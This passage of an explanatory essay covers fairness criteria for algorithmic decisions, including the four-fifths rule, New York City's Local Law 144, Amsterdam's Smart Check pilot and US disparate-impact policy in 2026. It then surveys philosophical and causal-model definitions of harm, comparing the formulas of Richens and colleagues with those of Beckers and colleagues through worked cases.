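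The 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule was chosen for practical reasons rather than on any deep principle. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to California in 1972, where, by one participant's account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. It also spared officials from running statistical tests, which were hard to do at the time. Federal regulators later used the rule to decide which cases deserved attention, and stated that they did not intend it as a legal definition. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and a federal court recently ruled that meeting the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence.

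Programmers nevertheless turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. Watkins and Chen found that popular fairness software computes the ratio of selection rates, compares it with 0.8 and calls the result "disparate impact". A court also considers which population to compare, what caused the gap, whether the employer needs the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, but the software omits all of these steps. A developer whose system passes the check can therefore wrongly believe that it complies with the law.

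### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The city has enforced this law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithms.

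The auditor calculates an impact ratio, each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The groups are sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, so an audit can reveal a bias against Black women that separate figures for women and for Black applicants would not show. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool predicts job performance. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

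Publication can pressure employers only if they publish. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, released an audit of how the city enforces the law. State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants who do not know that a tool has screened them are unlikely to complain.

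Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

### US policy in late 2026

The federal government is abandoning the four-fifths guideline. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. According to the opinion, an employer who fears liability for unequal hiring rates may start hiring by race to even them out. A similar tension arose with risk scores, where equal detention rates generally required a different cut-off for each race. The opinion also makes a disparate impact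 claim harder to prove, because a worker would have to show that a specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that serves the employer equally well and produces a smaller gap.

Former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Federal agencies have acted on it anyway. In July the government's personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

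Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. That statute has not changed, and workers can still sue under it. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from federal regulators. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Illinois and Maryland have passed bills to add such liability to state law, and that California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already have it. An employer in New York City must still publish the ratios that federal regulators no longer want to use, and a court may still consider them.

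### Decision trees

An institution without a rule to follow can choose a fairness criterion by using a decision tree, a series of questions. Aequitas, a free model-auditing toolkit that University of Chicago researchers released in 2018, includes a well-known one. Smart Check illustrates how the tree works.

A user of the tree first decides whether to compare how many people the model selects from each group or the mistakes it makes. Amsterdam chose mistakes. The user then decides whether the model leads to punishment or to help. An investigation is unpleasant and people can lose their benefits, so it counts as punishment, and the tree directs her to false positives. Finally, she chooses the people in each group among whom false positives should be equally common. Choosing everyone in the group gives Amsterdam's false positive share, choosing the people flagged gives the share of flags that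 are wrong, and choosing the people who did nothing wrong gives the false positive rate.

The tree quickly eliminates most of the criteria, and someone with no training in statistics can answer its questions. But the last answer determines whether the original Smart Check counts as harder on Dutch or on non-Dutch applicants, and the tree provides no basis for choosing that answer.

It is also not entirely clear whether a flag punishes or helps an applicant. The city expected Smart Check to save up to 125 people a year from debt collection by catching errors before they led to overpayments. For those people, a flag is help, and the harmful mistake is a false negative. The original model missed 56% of the Dutch applicants whose applications needed investigating and 41% of the non-Dutch ones, so on the "help" branch of the tree, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

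### Asking the public

If the remaining question is about values, an institution could ask the people affected. A recent study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* asked benefit recipients about AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of the technology. The study did not ask them to choose a fairness criterion, but the result resembles the Participation Council's response in Amsterdam.

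Other researchers have asked the public about the criteria themselves. In 2020 Galen Harrison and colleagues published an experiment with 502 workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant compared two imperfect models for granting bail. One model equalised one property between racial groups but not a second, and the other model did the reverse. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and on every trade-off a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular option.

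A year earlier, Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause had reached a different result. They showed participants pairs of algorithms and asked which was more discriminatory, choosing each new pair based on earlier answers to find the criterion that best matched each person's judgments. Demographic parity was the best match for most people in both scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer, and remained so when the researchers explained the alternatives.

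The two experiments offered people different choices, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. Neither sample consisted of defendants or patients subject to a real system, and a majority of the public might accept a criterion that places most of the errors on a minority. An institution can learn from such experiments that many people will find its criterion unfair, but they give it little reason to treat the most popular criterion as correct.

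### Lessons for choosing a criterion

Before comparing formulas, an institution should identify who bears each kind of error. Amsterdam did this when it considered what a needless investigation does to an applicant, and the Aequitas tree leads its users to do the same. The institution should also include enough groups, though only the Amsterdam case supports this second point. The city did not check how its correction affected parents, and the correction made their position worse.

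Institutions also benefit from choosing the criterion, and the result that would count as failure, before they see the results. Four of the measures in Amsterdam's table give conflicting results about which group the model treated worse, so an official who wanted to defend the model could have picked a measure that favored it. Because the city had already committed to one measure, it had to treat the pilot's result as unfavorable. New York specified a measure but no minimum, and a low ratio there has no automatic consequence. These are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways.

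The recorded outcome deserves as much attention as the criterion. Amsterdam admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly given it to non-Dutch applicants more often, the model would have learned to repeat their mistake, and some of its false positives would have been recorded as correct flags. COMPAS has a similar weakness because it was tested against arrests, not crimes. The four-fifths guideline avoids the problem at first by ignoring outcomes, but an employer who has to validate a test then needs a trustworthy measure of good work.

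Two further lessons come only from Amsterdam. First, the city tested its caseworkers by the same criterion as the model. Without that test, nobody could have known that stopping the pilot would return applicants to a biased process. Second, the Participation Council rejected the whole project two months before the first test results. By then the city had chosen what to equalise, but it had not agreed with the people on benefits whether to score them at all.

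## What do philosophers say harm is, and why do they disagree?

Amsterdam's officials wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations equally, but they did not define harm, and until recently few philosophers had tried to. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's 2012 complaint that, despite harm's supposed importance, "almost nobody bothers to say what it is". Many moral principles depend on the idea of harm. Doctors promise to do no harm, and John Stuart Mill argued that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to coerce anyone. Since Bradley's complaint, philosophers have proposed many definitions, and critics have found counterexamples to most.

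### Five definitions and five cases

Most of the definitions refer to well-being, or how well someone's life goes for her, which is what utility measures. The main ones are these:

- On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Its defenders include Joel Feinberg, Neil Feit, Hanna, and Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*.
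- On the temporal or historical account, a person suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. David Velleman has defended a version, as Judith Jarvis Thomson once did.
- On the non-comparative account, an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative. Elizabeth Harman's examples of bad states include pain and bodily damage. For Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, they are conditions that clash seriously with the person's will.
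- On Matthew Hanser's event-based account, a person suffers harm if she loses some of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence, or if something prevents her from gaining it.
- On the negative-influence account of Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being.

Five cases show how these accounts of harm differ. In the first, a billionaire loses $1,000. In the second, a magician gives a new arm to a man who has lost one, but it hurts when he raises it and often goes numb. In the third, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but decides to keep them. In the fourth, a thief steals a poor woman's savings, which another thief would otherwise have taken a moment later. In the fifth, a couple conceive a child who will have a painful disease but a life worth living. If they had waited a month, they would have had a different child.

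| | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Event-based | Negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire's loss | Harm | Harm | No harm | Depends | Harm |
| Imperfect arm | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Gift withheld | Harm | No harm | No harm | Depends | Unclear |
| First of two thieves | No harm | Harm | Harm | Depends | Harm |
| Child with a disease | No harm | No harm | Harm | No harm | Unclear |

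These verdicts assume that the money and the golf clubs affect well-being, that Robin is doing fine without the clubs, and that he would have received them if Batman had not changed his mind. Hanser's basic goods are things that make many parts of a happy life possible, so his verdicts on money and golf clubs depend on whether they count as basic goods. Johansson and Risberg consider cases like the third and fifth unclear.

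The accounts conflict on all five cases. Many people would say that the billionaire suffers a small harm, that the magician does none, that Batman merely fails to do Robin a favour, and that the thief harms his victim. Only the temporal account clearly gives all four answers. It has few defenders because it gives implausible answers in other cases. Johansson and Risberg imagine a mother who gives her son a drug just as he is recovering from a long illness, so that some of his symptoms become chronic. He is no worse off than he was the day before, so on the temporal account she hasn't harmed him.

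Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, replies that such a patient is still worse off than he was before he fell ill, and that the drug makes this harm last longer. This reply does not cover someone who was born with a painful condition and has never been better off.

Shiffrin prefers a non-comparative account because harms seem to matter more than benefits of similar size. A rescuer may break a trapped woman's arm to save her from drowning, even if he can't ask her first. But a surgeon may not break a healthy patient's arm without her consent, even if this would bring her a great benefit. If harm and benefit were just movements down and up one scale, the difference would be hard to explain. Shiffrin therefore accepts that the billionaire suffers no harm.

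Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, rejects that verdict and cites a harder case from Hanser, in which a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence. She is not badly off, but the injury has surely harmed her. He also objects that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will, and that a child isn't harmed when her mother orders her out of the mud, however strongly the child objects. The example of the imperfect arm is also Rabenberg's. Harman had argued that someone who improves a bad situation without making it good only prevents a worse state and doesn't cause a bad one. Rabenberg answers that having a mediocre arm is a new state, which the magician caused.

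### Failing to help

Bradley used the golf clubs example against the counterfactual account. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind about giving him the clubs, so on that account the change of mind harmed him. *Harm as negative prudential value* extends the objection. On the counterfactual account, anyone with a spare $10 would harm every stranger she meets by not handing it over.

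Hanna denies that the account has this consequence. The account applies to events, and not giving someone money is not obviously an event. Even a decision not to give counts as harm only if the stranger would have been better off without it. If the woman had not decided to keep her $10, she would probably never have thought about giving it away, and the stranger would be no richer.

Batman's case is different because he had planned to give Robin the clubs. Klocksiem discusses a similar case, in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie changes his mind so easily, he would probably have kept the hat anyway, so his decision made no difference to Jughead. Hanna thinks this is right if Archie is selfish. But suppose Archie kept the hat because a fashion critic mocked it and he began to worry that Jughead would dislike it. Without the critic's remark, he might well have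 given Jughead the hat, and the counterfactual account then implies that his change of mind harmed Jughead.

Hanna accepts this result. Suppose the Joker persuaded Batman to keep the golf clubs. If the Joker harmed Robin, he did so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so Hanna concludes that Batman's change of mind also harmed Robin, though only slightly. One could reply that neither of them harmed Robin, but preventing a benefit can be harmful. For example, a thief who steals medicine on its way to a dying patient harms her.

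Rabenberg separates the medicine from the golf clubs by holding that preventing a benefit harms someone only if it leaves her badly off. If Bob has a cold and someone warms the room, which keeps the germs alive for another day, that person has harmed him. If Bob is healthy and the warmth stops a pill from making him spectacularly fit, he has missed a benefit but suffered no harm to his health. The distinction fits both cases well, but it requires a threshold for being badly off, which the counterfactual account was designed to avoid.

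### Harm that would have happened anyway

The thieves illustrate what philosophers call preemption, in which one event produces a bad result before another can. On the counterfactual account, the first thief does no harm because his victim would have lost her savings anyway. Shiffrin rejects this kind of excuse. She writes that killing an innocent person is, other things being equal, harmful and wrong even if someone else would have killed that person immediately afterwards.

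Defenders of the account distinguish harm overall from harm in some respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall. Klocksiem and Hanna apply the distinction to another of Bradley's cases, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harms him in one respect, because it hurts, but not overall, unless the cannonball would have hurt less. Hanna adds, drawing on Feit, that an event also harms someone in one respect if it belongs to a group of events that together leave her worse off. If neither thief had been there, the woman would still have her savings, so the first thief harmed her in one respect but not overall.

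This is a reasonable way to treat the heart attack, but it doesn't help when the person who did the act would otherwise have done something worse. In an example from Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher. Without his anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered the philosopher. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefited the philosopher. Bradley objected that a man could then make his assaults beneficial by becoming a lunatic who would otherwise do much worse.

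Hanna's solution is to change the baseline for free acts. He asks what would have happened if the agent had not freely done anything of that type, rather than what would have happened without this particular act. He classifies acts by the agent's most fundamental intention, which in Knight's case was to hurt the philosopher. If Knight had not tried to hurt him at all, the philosopher would have been fine, so the choking was harmful overall.

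Under the revision, a thief harms the woman overall if he would otherwise have robbed her a moment later himself, but not if a different thief would have. This is awkward because she loses the same money either way. The revision makes the verdict depend on the agent's identity and intentions, whereas Hanna relied only on the effect on Robin when he argued that Batman had harmed him.

On Norcross's view, an act harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been under the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. When Knight chokes a philosopher, the police will compare this with leaving the philosopher alone, while Knight's therapist may compare it with what Knight used to do. Both can be right, just as the family and the hospital could both be right about the missed tumour. From this Norcross drew the more radical conclusion that harm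 cannot play a fundamental part in moral theory.

*Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that moral theorists can go on using it. Johansson and Risberg object that whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on the conversation, so if harm did, it would be hard to apply any moral rule against harming. They also point out that "harmful" doesn't vary with context the way "tall" does. A man who is tall among his colleagues may not be tall among basketball players, but a mosquito bite is harmful even when people are talking about deaths. This second argument doesn't address Norcross's view, which is about which alternative we compare the bite with. The natural alternative is no bite, whatever else people are discussing. The first argument is stronger, although Norcross could take it as a restatement of his own conclusion.

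A newer proposal tries to specify one alternative to compare with the act in every case. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) discusses the philosopher Immerman's definition, on which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been if the agent had done nothing to her. The choking then counts as harm. But the thieves are still a problem on an ordinary reading, because the second one is waiting even if the first does nothing. The definition also makes it hard to see how doing nothing could ever count as harm, even when a nurse lets a patient starve.

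### People who would not otherwise exist

The child with the painful disease is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Her parents seem to have done something wrong by not waiting. But she can't say she would have been better off if they had waited, because then she would not have existed, and she can't say she was better off before she was conceived.

On the non-comparative account, she can complain that her parents harmed her by causing her to exist in a bad state. But everyone else can make the same complaint, because every life includes some pain and having any child would therefore harm it in some respect.

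Gardner (2014) agrees with critics that the non-comparative account is inadequate, but argues that harm can still explain what is wrong in such cases. One way is to compare states instead of acts, so that an event harms a person if it causes a state without which she would have been better off. On this account, the child's conception harmed her because it caused her to have the disease, and she would have been better off without it.

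Johansson and Risberg test the simplest version of this idea with another case. Batman is ill, and a hundred fans are queuing to cure him. The first 99 each have a pill that would make him moderately well off. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries, so it would make him slightly better off still. The first fan cures him. If Batman had not ended up moderately well off, it would have been because he got the strawberry pill, and he would have been better off. The definition therefore implies that the first fan harmed him by curing him. Gardner's own version is more elaborate, but the example shows how changing a definition to handle one case can make it give the wrong answer in another.

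Bradley also thinks that parents can harm a child by creating it, and *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (Bradley 2012) argues that they can benefit it this way too.

### Bradley's seven requirements

In the paper that contains the golf clubs and the heart attack, Bradley set out seven requirements for a theory of harm, which Rabenberg quotes:

- It should fit the data, finding harm where there evidently is some and not where there evidently isn't.
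- It should not presuppose a particular theory of well-being.
- It should allow for different sorts of beings, not just healthy adult humans, to cause and suffer harm.
- It should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong.
- It should explain what all harms have in common.
- It should make harm worth caring about when people think about their own interests.
- It should make harm the sort of thing that moral rules could sensibly restrict.

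Bradley found that every existing account failed, and called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble". He suspected that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong, which would make their judgments a poor guide to what harm is. He recommended that moral philosophers stop using the concept and let it "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning objects released.

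Bradley rejected candidate definitions of harm one by one, so the next candidate might succeed. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, by contrast, covers every possible risk score. To prove that no definition of harm can succeed, philosophers would need exact requirements, and "fit the data" is not exact while they disagree about whether the billionaire or Robin suffers harm. Bradley didn't consider his list of requirements complete, and Rabenberg thinks philosophers should treat the requirements as guidelines, not constraints.

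Rabenberg also rejects the comparison with phlogiston, because chemists concluded that phlogiston doesn't exist, whereas Bradley's arguments show at most that moral theorists would do better not to talk about harm. Johansson and Risberg add that if moral disapproval distorts our judgments, anyone trying to define harm can discount some of the judgments that conflict with their definition.

### Do the requirements conflict?

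Even without a general proof, some of the requirements might be incompatible. Fitting the data can conflict with finding a common core, because a philosopher can cover each missed harm by adding another "or" to the definition until it becomes a list with no common core. However, Johansson and Risberg observe that adding an "or" cannot remove a case that the definition wrongly includes, such as the golf clubs.

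Neutrality about well-being also makes it harder for a definition of harm to fit the data. Suppose someone breaks an unconscious man's arm and restores it before he wakes. Rabenberg thinks this harms the man, but if well-being consists only of pleasure and pain, nothing ever went worse for him. A neutral definition cannot settle such a case without a theory of well-being, which is why *Harm as negative prudential value* doubts that the comparative accounts are neutral in any useful sense.

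Rabenberg suspects another conflict between the two requirements about morality. If harming is not wrong by definition, it may seem odd to demand that strict moral rules forbid it. He sees no problem if the demand is only that there be some moral reason not to harm people. This weaker demand seems enough, since there is a reason not to cause pain even though pain is not wrong by definition.

Batman's heart attack comes closest to a contradiction. Three claims about it cannot all be true:

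- The heart attack harmed Batman overall.
- A person always has a reason to avoid what harms her overall, whatever would happen instead.
- Batman had no reason to avoid the heart attack, because the cannonball would have killed him just as painfully.

Bradley found the first claim intuitive and, as Hanna reports, granted something close to the third. The second claim is one way to understand the requirement that harm be worth caring about, but it is stronger than it needs to be. Johansson and Risberg use a weaker principle: if one option would harm you and another would not, you have at least some reason to choose the one that would not. If both deaths would harm Batman, this principle does not apply to him, and the conflict disappears.

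The counterfactual account violates even this weaker principle in an example by Erik Carlson that Johansson and Risberg describe. Batman can press one of four buttons. The numbers here are invented.

| Button | Batman's well-being | If he had not pressed it, he would have pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 2 | 90 | Button 1 |
| 3 | 10 | Button 4 |
| 4 | 0 | |

Pressing button 2 leaves him 10 points worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account it harms him. Pressing button 3 leaves him 10 points better off, so it doesn't. By the principle, he has a reason to choose 10 points over 90, which is absurd.

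The problem arises because the definition gives each button its own baseline. If it compared every option with the same level of well-being, a harmful option would fall below that level and a harmless one would not, so the harmless one would always be better. Carlson's example therefore proves that one definition conflicts with one principle. It doesn't rule out other definitions, and nobody has shown that Bradley's seven requirements can't all be met together.

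Some defenders of the counterfactual account prefer to concede that harm matters less than people think. Hanna thinks it is an open question how much harm matters in general, since people tend to picture the worst cases. Feit has developed the most elaborate defence of this kind, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that it fails. A definition that covers trivial disappointments also can't by itself support a strict rule against harming people.

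### Combining the accounts

A philosopher can combine accounts of harm if each misses some harms that another captures. Rabenberg proposes that a person suffers harm if she becomes worse off in some respect than she was before, or if something prevents her from gaining a benefit and leaves her badly off. This definition matches most people's judgments about the billionaire, the arm, the golf clubs and the thieves, and it also covers the boy whose mother stops his recovery.

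Death is the obvious difficulty for Rabenberg's account. He assumes that a dead person has no level of well-being, so she is neither worse off than before nor badly off. He replies that most rival accounts face the same problem, and that death might be very bad for someone without being a harm. But killing is one of the first things anyone would call harmful, so this is a serious weakness in a theory meant to fit the data.

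On Unruh's hybrid definition, someone suffers harm if she is badly off or worse off than she was before. The child with the disease, the billionaire and the thief's victim therefore all suffer harm. Unruh separates the question of whether someone suffers harm from the question of who harmed them. The man with the imperfect arm can suffer harm even though the magician did not harm him, and the woman who lost her savings suffers harm no matter how many thieves were waiting. Philosophers disagree partly because they answer one of these questions with a definition built for the other. But separating the questions does not resolve the hardest cases for someone judging an action, who still needs a second theory to determine whether the first thief or the child's parents did the harming.

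Unruh argues that in both halves of her definition, something adversely affects the person's welfare. Johansson and Risberg make that common element the whole definition. They compare harm with other bad influences, such as a stock market crash, which can damage an economy even if another crash would have happened without it. In the same way, they say, the first of two bad events can damage a person's well-being.

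Other philosophers continue to refine the older accounts. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, defines harm as being caused to be worse off, and analyses the causation by contrasting events with alternatives. *What it means for an event to harm* combines causation with a historical baseline. Folland (2025), in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, replies to Bradley. Zhou's survey of the field still finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

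The negative-influence account avoids most of the counterexamples, but largely because it leaves open what an adverse effect is. Johansson and Risberg concede that it is less informative than its rivals, but they see it as a virtue that their definition leaves unclear cases unclear. They suspect that an event sometimes affects a person adversely because of what it causes, and sometimes because of what would have happened without it. If so, Bradley was wrong that harms have nothing in common, but applying the common element to a disputed case, or writing it as an equation, still requires first deciding which of these facts matters.

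## Do the mathematical definitions of harm disagree about the same cases?

Two research groups defined harm mathematically in 2022. Richens and colleagues started from what would have happened otherwise, and Beckers and colleagues started from what the act caused. Both groups noticed that many of the philosophers' hardest cases, such as the two thieves, match old puzzles about causation, and thought causal models could solve them. They still disagree about several cases, and each group has published objections to the other's definition.

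### The two definitions

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. Suppose someone takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome for a person is y. The harm to that person, compared with a baseline action ā, is

harm = Σ P(y* under ā | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have followed the baseline. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given everything that actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. The term is zero if she would have been no better off.

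This formula assigns zero harm to the first of two thieves, because the second would have stolen the same property anyway. Richens and colleagues therefore added path-specific harm, which counts only the causal routes that the modeller selects. Anything the act would have influenced through other routes keeps its actual value in the imagined world where the agent acted differently. In the thieves' case, the modeller can exclude the first thief's effect on the second. The second thief stole nothing in the real world, so he also steals nothing in the imagined one. The victim keeps her property there, so the harm equals its full value.

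Beckers and colleagues require two things before they count an act x as harming someone:

- The outcome o gives her a utility below the default utility d, a level that the modeller chooses to suit the situation.
- There is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

Their test for causation comes from Halpern's earlier work. The modeller changes x to x′ and may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. If the outcome changes to o′ for at least one choice of facts held fixed, x caused o. (A further condition removes irrelevant parts from compound causes.) Holding nothing fixed gives the ordinary "but-for" test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it.

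Batman's heart attack fails the but-for test, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway. But the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

To measure how large a harm is, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

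harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and take the largest value over all the alternatives that pass the causal test. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip, and we measure his utility in dollars. A customer with $30 in her wallet who leaves $1 harms him by 19. If she has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 4, because she could not have given him more than $5. If she has $30 and leaves $20, she does not harm him, although he would have been happier with $30.

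The definitions are closely related in simple cases. For cases with one action, one outcome and no uncertainty, Richens and colleagues show how to derive the second definition from their own by calculating the harm against every possible baseline, taking the largest figure, and counting it only if the person's utility is below the default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still separates the two approaches, dividing definitions of harm into causal and counterfactual ones and using Beckers and colleagues' definition as its example of a causal one.

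### Two treatments that save equally many people

Richens and colleagues give a medical example with two drugs. Treatment 1 cures 60 in 100 patients and has no effect on the other 40, who are resistant to it. Half of those 40 are robust enough to recover untreated, so treatment 1 saves 80 in 100. Treatment 2 also saves 80 in 100, but it kills the other 20, who are allergic to it. Resistance is independent of robustness and allergy.

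Treatment 1 either cures the patient or does nothing, so nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. With no treatment as the baseline, its expected harm is zero, compared with 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and that survival statistics alone cannot explain why.

Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they get 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They compare all three options at once and use being cured as the default. The table gives the number of patients harmed out of 100. The same model gives the figures for the other baselines and for leaving patients untreated under the second definition.

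| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Richens, baseline no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Richens, baseline treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Richens, baseline treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Beckers | 46 | 16 | 20 |

Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, 16 were not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it. Beckers and colleagues therefore say that giving them treatment 1 harmed them. Richens and colleagues reply that when a drug works less well than another for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, and call it harmful only if those patients would have done better with no treatment or a placebo. This seems right as a description of medical practice, but a widow who learns that the other drug would have saved her husband may not care how doctors usually report side effects.

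The difference between 16 and 20 in the last row comes from four patients who are not robust, are resistant to treatment 1 and are allergic to treatment 2, so they die whatever the doctor does. If they receive treatment 2, the drug kills them before the disease can, and Beckers and colleagues count this as harm, as they do with Batman's heart attack. If they receive treatment 1, they die of the disease and the drug plays no part. Under the but-for test, each treatment would harm 16 patients. The two groups of researchers thus agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but for unrelated reasons. Richens and colleagues count people who would have recovered untreated, while the ranking by Beckers and colleagues depends on the four patients who would have died anyway.

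Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the baseline, since a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. They conclude that it would make leaving patients untreated preferable to treatment 2. That follows only if the doctor minimises harm and ignores everything else. Richens and colleagues instead recommend maximising

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ says how strongly the doctor wants to avoid harm. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the doctor would withhold treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. The objection is much stronger against a rule that simply forbids harm.

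### Four disputed cases

Treatment 1 is one of four cases that Richens and colleagues use against the rival definition. In another, a soldier is drowning in a river and his officer could swim out to save him. Two enemy snipers are watching. Sniper A will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and sniper B will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and sniper B kills the soldier.

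If the officer had attempted a rescue, sniper A would have killed the soldier, so under Richens and colleagues' formula the officer did no harm. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us imagine a rescue while holding fixed that sniper A did not fire. Sniper B shoots only if there is no rescue, so in this imagined case the soldier lives. Under their definition, the officer's decision not to attempt a rescue therefore caused the death and, if the default is being alive, harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues call this a false positive, because the situation in which the soldier survives could never have arisen.

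Their example needs a small correction because, in their equations, a soldier whom nobody rescues dies whether or not anyone shoots him, so sniper B's bullet does not count as a cause of his death either. Adding a variable for whether he drowned fixes this in the same way as in the cannonball case, and the officer still counts as a cause. The verdicts therefore depend on which variables the modeller includes.

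In the longer version of their paper, published in 2024, Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler case of the same kind. Two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot someone, but one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer says, so the victim dies either way. It sounds natural to say that the officer caused the death if he gave the order, but much less natural if he gave none. Beckers and colleagues set the case aside as an unsolved problem about causation, not one specific to harm. They are right about where the problem comes from, but anyone who adopts their definition of harm will face the same problem.

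Another of their examples has the same difficulty. An agent can save either of two children but not both, and has no preference between them. She saves the first. If we hold fixed that the first child lives and imagine that she chose the second, both children live. Her choice therefore counts as harming her under their definition, even though saving the second child would have been just as bad. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm.

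The third disputed case extends the story of Batman's golf clubs. Batman again decides not to give the clubs to Robin. He doesn't know that a thief, Eve, is about to rob Robin and would not dare to if Robin were holding a club. Eve robs Robin. Richens and colleagues use keeping the clubs as the baseline, because Batman had no duty to give them away. Batman's action is therefore the same as the baseline, so it does no harm under their definition. They see it as another failure to benefit someone.

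Beckers and colleagues must set the default above the utility of being robbed for Eve's robbery to count as harm. But Batman's decision to keep his golf clubs also caused the robbery, so it counts as harm too. They accept this result, arguing that causing someone not to have golf clubs is very different from causing a thief to rob him, and that an act can be harmful without being blameworthy. Their answer looks less comfortable when their formula assigns both acts the same amount of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that Robin's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she doesn't and he has no clubs, and 1 if he has the clubs. With a default of 0.5, the formula assigns a harm of 0.5 to both Eve's robbery and Batman's decision.

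In the fourth case, the definitions disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose, with sums changed from the original example, that a thief steals $50 from a man who has $100, and a friend who notices gives him $50. If the default is the $100 he started with, the man has not fallen below it, so Beckers and colleagues find no harm. Their formula gives a harm of $50 only if the default is at least $150, the amount he would have had with the gift but no theft. A larger theft with a larger gift would require an even higher default, but it makes little sense to say that a man with $100 should expect more because someone is about to rob him.

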